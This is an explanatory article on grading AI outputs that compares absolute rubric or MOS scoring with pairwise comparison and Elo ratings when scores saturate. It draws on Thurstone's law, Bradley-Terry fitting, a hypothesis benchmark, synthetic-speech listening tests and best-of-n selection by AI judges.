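# Pairwise Comparison with Elo Ratings versus Absolute Scoring When Graders Saturate a Rating Scale

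## Two ways to grade, and what happens when a scale fills up

People and AI models grade the output of AI systems in two main ways, absolute scoring and pairwise comparison. In absolute scoring, the grader looks at one output by itself and gives it a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Papers on AI evaluation also call this pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the grader looks at two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Researchers usually call an AI grader a judge.

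A hotel guest who leaves four stars out of five is giving an absolute score. An optician who flips between two lenses and asks which one is clearer is running a pairwise comparison. Most patients find that question much easier than rating the clarity of a single lens out of ten.

The choice between the methods matters most when the outputs are good. When nearly every answer scores at or near the top of the scale, the scale is saturated, and the scores no longer show the real differences that remain. Comparison can recover some of those differences, because a grader who would give both answers a 5 may still prefer one of them. But the grader may prefer it for a bad reason, such as a grammar slip in the other answer. How much comparison recovers, and with what drawbacks, depends on how graders form their judgments.

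### A judgment as a noisy reading

The standard account comes from Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two samples several times sometimes change their verdict. He concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value. In modern terms, each sample has an underlying quality, and each judgment is a noisy reading of it.

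Comparing two samples means taking a noisy reading of each one's quality and picking the higher. If the samples are equally good, each wins half the time. The larger the gap between them relative to the noise, the more often the better one wins. The share of wins therefore indicates the size of the gap, even though each judgment only picks A or B.

Thurstone worked out five versions of the law, each with more simplifying assumptions than the last. In the simplest, which he called Case V, all samples have the same amount of noise and the two readings do not influence each other. Then

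gap in quality = 1.4142 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations that matches the share of wins on a normal curve, and the unit of the gap is the standard deviation of one reading. The factor 1.4142 is the square root of 2; it appears because the difference between two noisy readings is noisier than either reading alone. If one sample wins 76% of the time, z is about 0.71, and the two samples lie one standard deviation apart.

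Thurstone warned that win shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable evidence of the gap between two competitors. When the share rises from 99% to 99.9%, the formula's estimate of that gap rises from 3.3 to 4.4 standard deviations, so a few stray votes can change it a lot. Pairwise comparison therefore also saturates when the competitors are very unequal, and it works best on close pairs.

Thurstone also saw why comparing samples might be steadier than scoring them. A grader in a generous mood would give higher absolute scores, but when comparing two samples would overrate both and still choose the same one.

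### From wins to ratings

Most rankings of AI systems use a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley-Terry model. Each competitor has a positive number for its strength, and

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952. Thurstone's law uses the normal curve to turn gaps into probabilities, while Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the fitted results are usually very similar.

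The model assumes that odds multiply, which lets a ranking place competitors that have never been compared with each other. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. A grader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks this assumption. The plain model also can't give a finite strength to a competitor that has won every comparison, because a higher strength always fits a perfect record better.

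The Elo rating, which the chess master Arpad Elo devised for ranking players, puts the same strengths on a friendlier scale. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, set out the two formulas as they apply to language models. The first gives the score that A should expect against B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The second formula updates the rating after each game:

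new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and, in chess, a draw as 0.5. The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg) gives the World Chess Federation's K values as 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players rated above 2,400.

Suppose system A is rated 1600, system B is rated 1500, and K is 32. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points, and moves to 1611.5, while B drops to 1488.5. If B wins, it gains 20.5 points and A loses 20.5, because an upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does.

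Chess players' skill changes, so it makes sense to update their ratings after each game. A released AI model normally stays the same between comparisons, and updating ratings after each one makes the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Leaderboards therefore tend to fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once, then convert the fitted strengths to an Elo scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses the usual conversion, which is 1500 plus about 174 times the natural logarithm of the strength.

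Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every system's rating leaves every predicted win rate (the share of comparisons a system wins, with a tie as half a win) unchanged. Notes from the University at Buffalo call Elo ratings "expressly relative". If ten systems all give dangerous medical advice, Elo will still rank them, and the top system may lead the bottom one by 300 points. Nothing in the ratings would show that all ten are unfit for use. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, generally favours win rates over raw scores for AI judges, but says that anyone who needs a safety threshold or has to weigh costs against benefits needs an absolute scale.

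Even the gaps between ratings can be inaccurate. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges rate 55 models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two AI answers, and compared the results with ratings from the human votes. The judges got the order mostly right, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98 (1 would be the identical order). But their ratings differed from the human ones by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge, and tended to be too low for weak models and too high for strong ones.

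Kargi and Salinas blame the conversion of judgments into wins and losses. Their judges graded each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, but a 9 to 8 win counted exactly as much as an 8 to 2 win. When they gave the model a win probability based on the size of the score difference, the average error fell to 17.9 points. The absolute scores held information that the wins and losses left out, which favours absolute scoring, at least where the grader spreads the scores out.

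### Three ways for scores to lose the differences

Graders often do not spread their scores across the scale. Scores lose information in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

The first is that scores pile up at the top of the scale. Sood reanalysed 480 answers that had scores from a cheap AI judge, GPT-4.1-nano, and reference scores from the stronger GPT-5. GPT-4.1-nano put 86.3% of the answers at 0.85 or higher on a scale that ends at 1, while GPT-5 put only 47.9% there. In a benchmark in *Before the Action* (2026), 95% to 98% of assessments in scientific fields were 4.0 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5.

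Whether scores pile up depends on the grader as well as the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four AI judges scored the same set of solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used most of the range, while the two from Alibaba's Qwen family gave scores clustered near 10, a difference that the quality of the solutions cannot explain.

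Scores can also be too coarse, which happens when the grader uses only a few of the available values. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 distinct values on a scale of 0 to 100, and 67% of answer pairs tied. In Sood's sample, 61% of all scores were exactly 0.85. Coarseness can occur anywhere on a scale, including the middle, and it produces ambiguous ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes the same problem in human ratings from an educational dataset, where a true tie looks the same as a quality gap smaller than one step of the scale.

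Sood's figures give some idea of the information lost in those ties. When the cheap judge gave two answers different scores, its order agreed with GPT-5's 73.6% of the time. When it gave them the same score, GPT-5 was about equally likely to have rated either one higher. Sood takes this as a reason to use AI judges to compare answers rather than to assign absolute scores. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because the cheap judge was never asked to compare answers, and the comparisons in that sample were made by subtracting absolute scores. It does show that the order of the scores was more trustworthy than their level.

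Some ties are correct. Sood also matched 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts. The judge tied 12 of the 14 pairs that compared the base system with a clone of itself, where a tie is the right answer, and only 2 of the 20 that compared it with an unhelpful system.

Finally, a grader may squeeze all scores towards the middle, so that a superb piece of work gets a 7 and a poor one a 6. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which absolute ratings of academic papers fell mostly at 6 and 7, while pairwise comparison was better at selecting papers that later collected citations. In principle, this is the mildest of the three problems, because the order survives and anyone can stretch the scores back out if the grader uses fine enough steps. The 2026 paper's own experiments are consistent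 with this. Measured against human scores, comparison had an advantage because of where the absolute scores sat on the scale, not because of how they ordered the papers, and the advantage disappeared when each method worked at its own base rate.

Once a grader has given two answers a 5, rescaling the scores can't recover the difference between them, because the data no longer contains it.

### A gap of 0.4 under a ceiling of 5

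A hypothetical example shows how large the loss can be. Answers from system A have a true quality of 5.6 and those from system B 5.2, but the scale stops at 5. Each reading by the grader has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The grader rounds the reading to the nearest whole number and records 5 if it is higher than that.

A scores below 5 only when a reading falls below 4.5, which is 2.2 standard deviations below A's true quality and happens 1.4% of the time. For B, 4.5 is only 1.4 standard deviations below true quality, and readings fall below it 8.1% of the time. The mean scores are about 4.99 for A and 4.92 for B. The true gap of 0.4 has shrunk to 0.07, and what remains reflects only how often each system scores a 4.

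If the grader instead compares the answers directly, with the same noise in each reading, the difference between the two readings averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A therefore wins about 71% of the time, which is odds of 2.5 to 1, or about 159 Elo points. Applying Thurstone's formula to that 71% gives a gap of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise in a single reading, or 0.4 points of quality. This recovers the whole gap but not the systems' absolute levels, since two systems with true qualities of 2.6 and 2.2 would produce the same 71% and the same 159 points.

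An evaluator can only estimate these averages from a sample of answers. The usual standard for detecting a difference allows a 5% risk of a false alarm if the systems are equal and requires an 80% chance of catching the gap if it is real. For scores, the number of answers needed from each system is roughly 7.85 × (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores) / (gap in mean scores)². The table shows this number for the example and for two variants that separate the effect of the cap from the effect of the rounding.

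| Grading method | Gap in mean scores | Needed to detect it | Answers to read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, capped at 5 | 0.07 | about 154 answers per system | about 308 |
| Any decimal, capped at 5 | 0.09 | about 63 answers per system | about 126 |
| Whole numbers, no cap | 0.40 | about 32 answers per system | about 65 |
| Any decimal, no cap | 0.40 | about 25 answers per system | about 50 |
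| Pairwise comparison | none | about 40 comparisons | about 80 |

Pairwise comparison easily beats absolute scoring on a capped scale, but absolute scoring on an uncapped scale beats comparison, even with whole numbers. The loss comes from the cap, not from absolute scoring itself. Rounding alone does little harm, but it makes a cap considerably worse because scores between 4.5 and 5 round up to 5, which erases small shortfalls that a finer scale would have kept.

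The cap also makes absolute scoring less sensitive as systems improve. If both systems improve by one point, to 6.6 and 6.2, nearly every score is a 5, and an evaluator would need some 26,000 scored answers per system to detect the same gap of 0.4. Pairwise grading would still need 40 comparisons.

A team whose scores have piled up at the top of its scale can switch to pairwise comparison, or it can make more room at the top with harder criteria or finer distinctions among good answers. The second option works only if graders use the extra room, and the Qwen judges did not use it when they had ten points available.

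The example assumes that a grader's readings are equally noisy in both methods. Thurstone's remark about moods suggests that comparing may be steadier, and there is decent evidence that this is true for people. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers recruited 100 workers for each experiment and randomly assigned each worker to compare items or give numbers. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes, with a tie as half a mistake.

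Direct comparison produced fewer errors in six of the seven experiments. When workers judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% for direct comparisons and 17% for comparisons derived from numbers. For people's ages it was 13% against 17%, and for the pitch of piano notes 20% against 29%. The exception was advertising taglines, at 44% against 42%, which had no right answer, so these figures measure disagreement between workers. A worker who guesses an age or a distance can name any plausible number, so most of these results reflect less noise in direct comparisons rather than a ceiling on the scale.

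The same work proves that, if the noise is normally distributed, the expected error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as judgments accumulate. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how noisy a single judgment is under each. In the invented example, comparison would match the ideal uncapped scale for the same number of answers read if side-by-side viewing cut the noise in each reading from 0.5 to about 0.39. That reduction seems achievable for a human grader judging circles, but whether it is for an AI judge reading essays is an open question.

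An Elo gap measures quality differences in units of the grader's inconsistency, so a more consistent grader produces a larger gap for the same answers. In the example, halving the noise to 0.25 raises A's win rate to 87% and its lead from 159 to 332 Elo points. Point differences from two different graders are therefore not directly comparable.

### What comparison costs

Comparing every pair of n competitors takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of competitors. Ten competitors require 45 comparisons and a hundred require 4,950, while scoring each competitor once requires 10 and 100 gradings, respectively. Each comparison also involves reading two outputs, so judging all 4,950 pairs on a single prompt takes 9,900 readings.

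Position bias can double the bill. Many graders favour an output because it comes first, or because it comes second, so careful evaluators present each pair twice with the order reversed. (Chess has a counterpart: Berg found that the first move is worth about 35 Elo points.)

Comparing two outputs doesn't necessarily take twice as long as scoring one, at least for people. In all seven Mechanical Turk experiments, workers finished the comparison version of the task faster than the numerical version. For the circles, the median times were 98 seconds for comparison and 181 seconds for numerical scoring.

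Graders don't have to compare every pair. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six AI judges which of two medical exam questions would be harder for examinees. One of their two sets had 667 questions, or 222,111 possible pairs. They used 13,520 of those pairs, which gave about 40 comparisons per question. For most judges, 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave about 95% of the accuracy of the full 40.

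*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* also covers why the choice of pairs matters. A chain, in which each competitor meets only its neighbours, is a poor design because errors build up along it. Comparing everyone with one common opponent is, in theory, about as good as comparing all pairs, but in practice that opponent has to be well chosen. Kargi and Salinas note that an opponent that is far too strong or too weak gives nearly one-sided results and barely separates the candidates, which is Thurstone's problem with the 99% win share.

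Xiong and colleagues also had the same six judges rate each question's difficulty directly, from 0 to 100. Across two exams, comparisons tracked the real difficulty better than ratings in 11 of 12 cases. For the best judge, the rank correlation on the larger set was 0.42 with comparisons and 0.35 with ratings. But comparison used roughly 40 times as many calls to the judge, because each question got one rating but took part in about 40 comparisons, each run in both orders. With only five comparisons per question, the best judge still did better by comparing on one exam (0.38 against 0.35) but slightly worse on the other (0.40 against 0.41).

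More comparisons barely helped the weakest of the six judges, whose correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.17 on the larger set as its comparisons increased from 5 to 40 per question. A single absolute rating per question from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, reached a correlation of 0.44 on that exam's test questions, about the same as the best prediction Xiong and colleagues built by combining the smaller models' comparisons with other signals. Where a better grader is available, it may be a better use of money than a few thousand more comparisons.

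## Scores crowded at the top: a hypothesis benchmark and synthetic speech

In a real evaluation, nobody knows the true gap in quality between systems, so a grading method can't be checked against it the way it can with invented data. A method that spreads systems far apart may be detecting real differences or just producing bigger numbers. This problem comes up in a recent benchmark of AI-written hypotheses, and speech researchers have dealt with it for years.

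### Hypotheses graded both ways

*Before the Action*, published in July 2026, tests whether AI models can propose good hypotheses before anyone has reached a conclusion. Its 988 cases come from journal articles, conference papers, company filings, engineers' reports on system outages and official accident investigations. AI agents rewrote each source, keeping the facts and removing the conclusions. In an accident case, for example, a model gets the timeline, equipment readings and alarms, and must suggest what went wrong and which facts support each suggestion.

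Cases in three scientific domains (biomedical science, machine learning and social science) require a single hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Cases in three analytical domains (financial analysis, IT operations and safety investigation) allow several hypotheses. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were each tested twice, once answering in a single pass and once working through a series of analytic techniques. The 31st entry, called the Reference, contained hypotheses that GPT-5.4 had drawn from the original documents, including their conclusions.

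The main judge was an AI model, Seed 2.0 Pro. For absolute scoring, it used a rubric and scored each criterion separately from 1 to 5. It scored each hypothesis on how firmly it rests on the facts of the case, how much insight it adds, and how well the evidence supports it. In the analytical domains, it also scored the whole set of hypotheses on its breadth, how distinct the hypotheses are, and how useful they would be to an investigator. For pairwise comparison, the same judge read two entries for the same case and chose one of five verdicts, from A much better to B much better. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties.

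Nearly all the rubric scores in the scientific domains were 4.0 or higher, and GPT-5.4's average of 4.96 in machine learning leaves almost no room for a better model to show it. Among the single-pass entries, the rubric put less than one point between the best and worst models in every domain, while comparison put 345 to 490 Elo points between the best and worst entries. (The rubric figure leaves out the Reference. With it, the spread is 1.25 points in financial analysis and 1.06 in IT operations.)

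Scores were much more crowded at the top on some criteria than on others. In financial analysis, the Reference averaged 5.00 for breadth, distinctness and usefulness, so it must have received a 5 on all three in each of the 114 cases. For insight, the Reference averaged 4.71, the best model 4.25 and the weakest 3.09. A team that wanted to keep absolute scoring could therefore give more weight to insight, where scores were further from the maximum.

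### Why Elo points can't be divided by rubric points

*Before the Action* divides the Elo spread by the rubric spread and reports a "compression ratio" that ranges from 430 to 725 across domains. In biomedical science, 345 Elo points divided by 0.80 rubric points is about 430.

The ratio is meaningless because both units are arbitrary and could be changed without altering any judgment. Rescaling the rubric scores to run from 0 to 100 would turn the gap of 0.80 into 20 points and reduce the ratio to 17. If the researchers instead left the fitted strengths as natural logarithms, 345 Elo points would become about 2, and the ratio would be 2.5.

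The Elo spread also depends on the judge. A second AI model, MiMo-V2-Pro, judged the same single-pass entries and ranked them much as the first judge had, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 by domain. But the spread in safety investigation fell from 460 points to 289, which would cut the compression ratio there by more than a third, even though the entries and their rubric scores stayed the same.

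It is fairer to compare each gap with its own noise. A gap of 0.80 between rubric averages is very large if a new set of cases would typically move an average by 0.02, but it means little if the typical movement is 0.5. The paper gives no standard errors for the ratings or the rubric averages, so readers can't do the full calculation.

The scale does limit the rubric's noise, however. The highest biomedical average was Claude Sonnet 4.6's 4.79, and scores between 1 and 5 with that average have a variance of at most (5 − 4.79) × (4.79 − 1), or 0.80. For the lowest single-pass average, Kimi K2.5's 3.99, the limit is 3.02. Even if the two models' errors were perfectly negatively correlated, the standard error of the gap over 244 cases would be at most 0.17. The 0.80-point gap between the models is more than four times that, so the rubric clearly separates the best model from the worst despite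 its narrow spread.

Pairwise comparison should help most when models are close in quality, but the published figures don't show whether it does. In biomedical science, the single-pass entries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were within 0.03 rubric points and 26 Elo points of each other, and either gap could be noise. The benchmark's code and data are public, so someone could test this properly by resampling the cases many times, recomputing both rankings each time, and counting how many pairs of models each method reliably puts in the same order.

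### Which ranking is right?

The two methods also ranked the entries differently. The Kendall correlation between their rankings ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across domains, which means they put 76% to 91% of pairs of entries in the same order.

Of the 31 entries, 28 ranked differently by rubric than by comparison. The Reference rose from 8th by comparison to 1st by rubric, and GPT-5.4 Mini's single-pass entry rose from 23rd to 13th. The top three entries by comparison each fell three places. Among the single-pass entries in financial analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 2nd to 6th.

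Saturation doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between the rankings. If crowded scores had scrambled the rubric's order, the rankings should agree least in the scientific domains, where the crowding was worst. Instead, the published averages for all 31 entries give Kendall correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 in the scientific domains and 0.62 to 0.66 in the analytical ones, though they don't reproduce the reported low of 0.52.

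A likelier explanation is that the judge applied different criteria under the two methods. For comparisons, it was instructed to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loose ones, and to look for each entry's weakest hypothesis. The rubric awards points for breadth and averages the quality of the hypotheses. That difference would matter mainly in the analytical domains, where an entry can contain several hypotheses.

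Human experts made 1,500 pairwise choices in three domains. The AI judge assessed the same pairs, and its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the experts' ranking. This is good evidence that the judge compares hypotheses much as experts do, at least in finance and social science (in biomedical science the correlation was only 0.53). The agreement doesn't show that pairwise comparison is better than rubric scoring, because no expert gave rubric scores.

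The experts' rankings can also serve as a check on the two full leaderboards. For the 15 models that appear in all the lists, the experts' order is slightly closer to the rubric's:

| Domain | Rank correlation with rubric order | Rank correlation with comparison order |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Financial analysis | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Social science | 0.77 | 0.63 |

This is weak evidence for the rubric, since there are only 15 models and the experts saw only a sample of the pairs. In financial analysis, most of the difference comes from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lost every comparison the experts judged but came sixth of the 15 on the comparison leaderboard. Without that model, the correlations are 0.83 for the rubric and 0.77 for comparison. Still, nothing in the benchmark shows that the comparison ranking, which the researchers treat as the primary one, is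 more accurate.

### Synthetic speech near the ceiling

Speech researchers have more evidence on this question because they have run both kinds of test on the same systems and repeated many of the tests. Their standard absolute measure is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate one clip at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and a system's score is the average over listeners and clips.

In *Position*, a paper on evaluating synthetic speech, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe MOS as the dominant test and warn that its scores saturate as systems improve. *TTSDS2* (2025) covers 20 openly available systems released between 2022 and 2024. Developers had reported scores within 0.05 of those for human recordings for three of the systems, and higher scores than human recordings for four. Some of those scores came from comparisons rather than MOS.

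In practice the ceiling is lower than 5, because listeners don't give recordings of real people a perfect score. In a 2022 test, those recordings averaged 4.52, so a system that sounded exactly like a person would score about the same.

### Scores depend on the rest of the test

A mean opinion score also depends on what else the listeners hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from a large test in which every listener had rated clips from 187 sources, mostly speech systems from roughly the previous decade. They then ran four new tests, each limited to about the top half of the previous test's sources by original score. The last test had only the top 11, five of which were recordings of real people.

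In the original test, no clip from those 11 sources received a 1. When listeners heard only the top 11, they gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale regardless of how good the clips are. The effect was partial, since listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones.

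The narrower test also revealed differences that were not visible in the original. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11, the difference was significant for 2 in the original test and 25 in the new one. The larger sample explains little of this, because the number of ratings per source rose only from 304 to 384. The order also changed, with a rank correlation of just 0.31 between the two tests, so most of the original order at the top was unreliable.

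Removing weak systems is therefore another way to fix saturation without pairwise comparison. It works because people remember the other clips. An AI judge that scores each answer in a separate call has no access to the others, so it would probably need other answers in its prompt to get the same benefit.

The drawback is that a mean opinion score (MOS) is less absolute than it looks. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests used different listeners, sentences and set-ups, so range-equalizing bias may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is consistent with listeners marking a system down as its competitors improve. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that an MOS obtained in isolation isn't meaningful. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing new and old systems in the same listening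 test.

### What side-by-side listening recovered

Pairwise comparison avoids range-equalizing bias, according to *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024), because listeners only have to choose between two clips. The clearest demonstration that it can recover lost differences is *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the test in which human recordings scored 4.52. *NaturalSpeech* compared four speech systems with those recordings, using 50 sentences and 20 listeners per sentence for each method. In the pairwise version, listeners heard the system and the human recording side by side and rated their preference from −3 to 3.

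The table converts the reported p-values into standard errors, so that each gap is measured against its own noise.

| System | MOS (recordings: 4.52) | MOS gap in standard errors | Side-by-side preference | Preference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 4.32 | 4.4 | −0.30 | 9.2 |
| Glow-TTS | 4.33 | 4.8 | −0.23 | 8.3 |
| Grad-TTS | 4.37 | 2.5 | −0.23 | 6.8 |
| VITS | 4.49 | 1.2 | −0.19 | 3.6 |

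MOS ratings showed no statistically significant difference between VITS and the human recordings (p = 0.24), but listeners clearly preferred the human recordings when they compared the two side by side (p = 0.0003). Across the four systems, the gaps relative to their noise were 1.7 to 3.1 times as large in side-by-side tests as in MOS tests. Listeners heard two clips per side-by-side judgment, but doubling the number of MOS ratings would raise the MOS ratios by a factor of only about 1.4, so side-by-side listening is more sensitive even for the same number of clips heard.

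Its advantage was greatest for VITS, the system closest to the recordings. *VITS2* (2023) reports a similar result for a successor to VITS. The successor scored only 0.09 higher than VITS in MOS but won the direct comparison by 0.20 (±0.105).

Side-by-side comparisons don't always show a difference in quality. When listeners compared Tan and colleagues' own system with the recordings, the average preference was −0.01, which was not significantly different from zero.

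However, the standard errors in the table are probably too small. *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) repeated 113 listening tests at Google and found that the usual calculation underestimated the variation between repeats by a factor of 2.8 for MOS and 1.7 for side-by-side (A/B) tests. The calculation treats every rating as independent, but one listener usually rates many clips, and a generous listener scores all of them higher. If the same correction applied to VITS, its loss to the human recordings would shrink from 3.6 standard errors to about 2.2, which is still significant by the usual standard.

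Camp and colleagues also tested how repeatable each method is. A/B test results had a correlation of 0.975 with their repeats, compared with 0.835 for the difference between two systems' separate MOS tests. When the researchers matched each system with a random opponent, which was usually further from it in quality, the MOS correlation rose to 0.945. MOS is therefore nearly as repeatable as A/B testing when the systems are far apart in quality, but falls behind when they are close.

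That comparison is somewhat unfair to MOS, because the two systems' scores came from separate tests, often with different listeners. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, ran new tests on clips from a 2013 speech synthesis competition and judged the methods "broadly equally valid". Their result is a reason not to dismiss MOS, but the clips are a poor test of saturation because they predate the systems whose scores now cluster at the top of the scale.

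Some teams combine the two methods, as *SAM Audio* (2025) does to evaluate a system that picks out individual sounds from recordings. The researchers judged MOS too insensitive to detect small improvements and found that preferences alone could not show whether the output was good enough to use. They therefore presented outputs side by side and asked listeners to rate them on an absolute scale.

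## Choosing the best of several answers when most scores tie

The speech tests compared whole systems by averaging many ratings of each, so two systems could tie on most clips and still end up with different means. In best-of-n selection, each answer may get only one score, which leaves nothing to average. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, an AI judge scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. If the top answers tie, the software has to pick one of them at random.

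### A decent correlation and a poor choice

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much tied scores hurt the choice of the best answer, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four serious answers from Llama models and a fifth, deliberately bad one, which the main analysis leaves out. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The study takes the dataset's reference score for each answer as given, so "quality" in its results means agreement with those scores.

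Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best of the four only 31.6% of the time, and a blind pick would manage about 25%. The study also reports a measure called recovery:

recovery = (quality of chosen answers − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

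Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

Scores can correlate strongly with quality across prompts and still be useless for choosing among the answers to one prompt. In an invented example, four answers to an easy prompt have qualities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and four answers to a hard prompt have qualities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The judge gives every answer to the easy prompt a 95 and every answer to the hard prompt a 60. The correlation between score and quality over all eight answers is 0.97, because the answers to the easy prompt are better and score higher. But the scores within each prompt are identical, so recovery is zero.

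The real data showed a milder version of this. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt, reduced the correlation between the two sets from 0.47 to 0.27. Because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, ties were common, especially for first place. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of the prompts.

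Testing a judge on easy cases hides the problem. When the study put the deliberately bad answers back in, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling good answers apart.

### The same pairs, scored and compared

The study had GPT-5 grade 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two, to test whether it could detect differences that its scores didn't show. In the comparisons, GPT-5 could choose A, B or a tie.

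| Measure | Absolute scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when there was no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct overall, with a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The most informative pairs are the 3,662 with tied absolute scores but different reference scores. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest quality gaps to 94.1% for the largest. GPT-5 could therefore tell most of these answers apart, and Sood's reanalysis had not shown whether it could.

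In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raises the accuracy of both methods. Even if both methods got all 500 right, their accuracy on the other 6,500 would be about 57% for scores and 79% for comparisons, so the advantage of comparisons doesn't depend on the easy pairs.

Choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two, however, and the evidence on four is mixed. On 3,741 prompts with some comparisons available, but hardly any with all six possible, ranking the four answers by their wins raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. When the study ran all six comparisons, recovery was higher with absolute scoring. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, it was 26.2% for scores and 12.3% for comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% for scores and 68.6% for comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of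 text that AI companies charge for.

These samples are very small, and GPT-5's absolute scores did so much better on them than in the main benchmark (79.8% against 21.0%) that the two tests are hardly comparable. Still, the results show that success on pairs may not carry over to a choice among four.

The choice of judge mattered as much as the method. On a shared sample of about 500 prompts, recovery from absolute scores alone ranged from 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge to 69.4% with GPT-5.2.

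### Getting more out of a single score

Since GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart, there may be a way to get that information without comparisons. Rescaling the scores can't provide it, because tied answers stay tied. Across five judges, recalibration improved the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Including each answer's length in the recalibration broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points. But agreement with the reference on which answer was better fell by 3.7 points, so length was a poor tiebreaker.

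Asking the judge to score each answer several times works slightly better than asking once. Averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but it raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4% and took five times as many calls to the judge. Asking again only when the top answers were close got most of that gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

A more promising method uses information that the judge has already produced. Before a language model writes a score, it calculates a probability for each number it could write. Software normally keeps the most likely number and discards the rest. The probability-weighted score multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 9 and gives these probabilities:

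| Answer | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 9 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 8 | 8.30 |
| B | 35% | 55% | 10% | 8 | 7.75 |

For answer A, the sum is 0.10 × 7 + 0.50 × 8 + 0.40 × 9, or 8.30. The most likely scores tie at 8, while the weighted scores put A ahead by 0.55. (If the model gives some probability to words that aren't scores, the sum has to be divided by the total probability of the numbers.)

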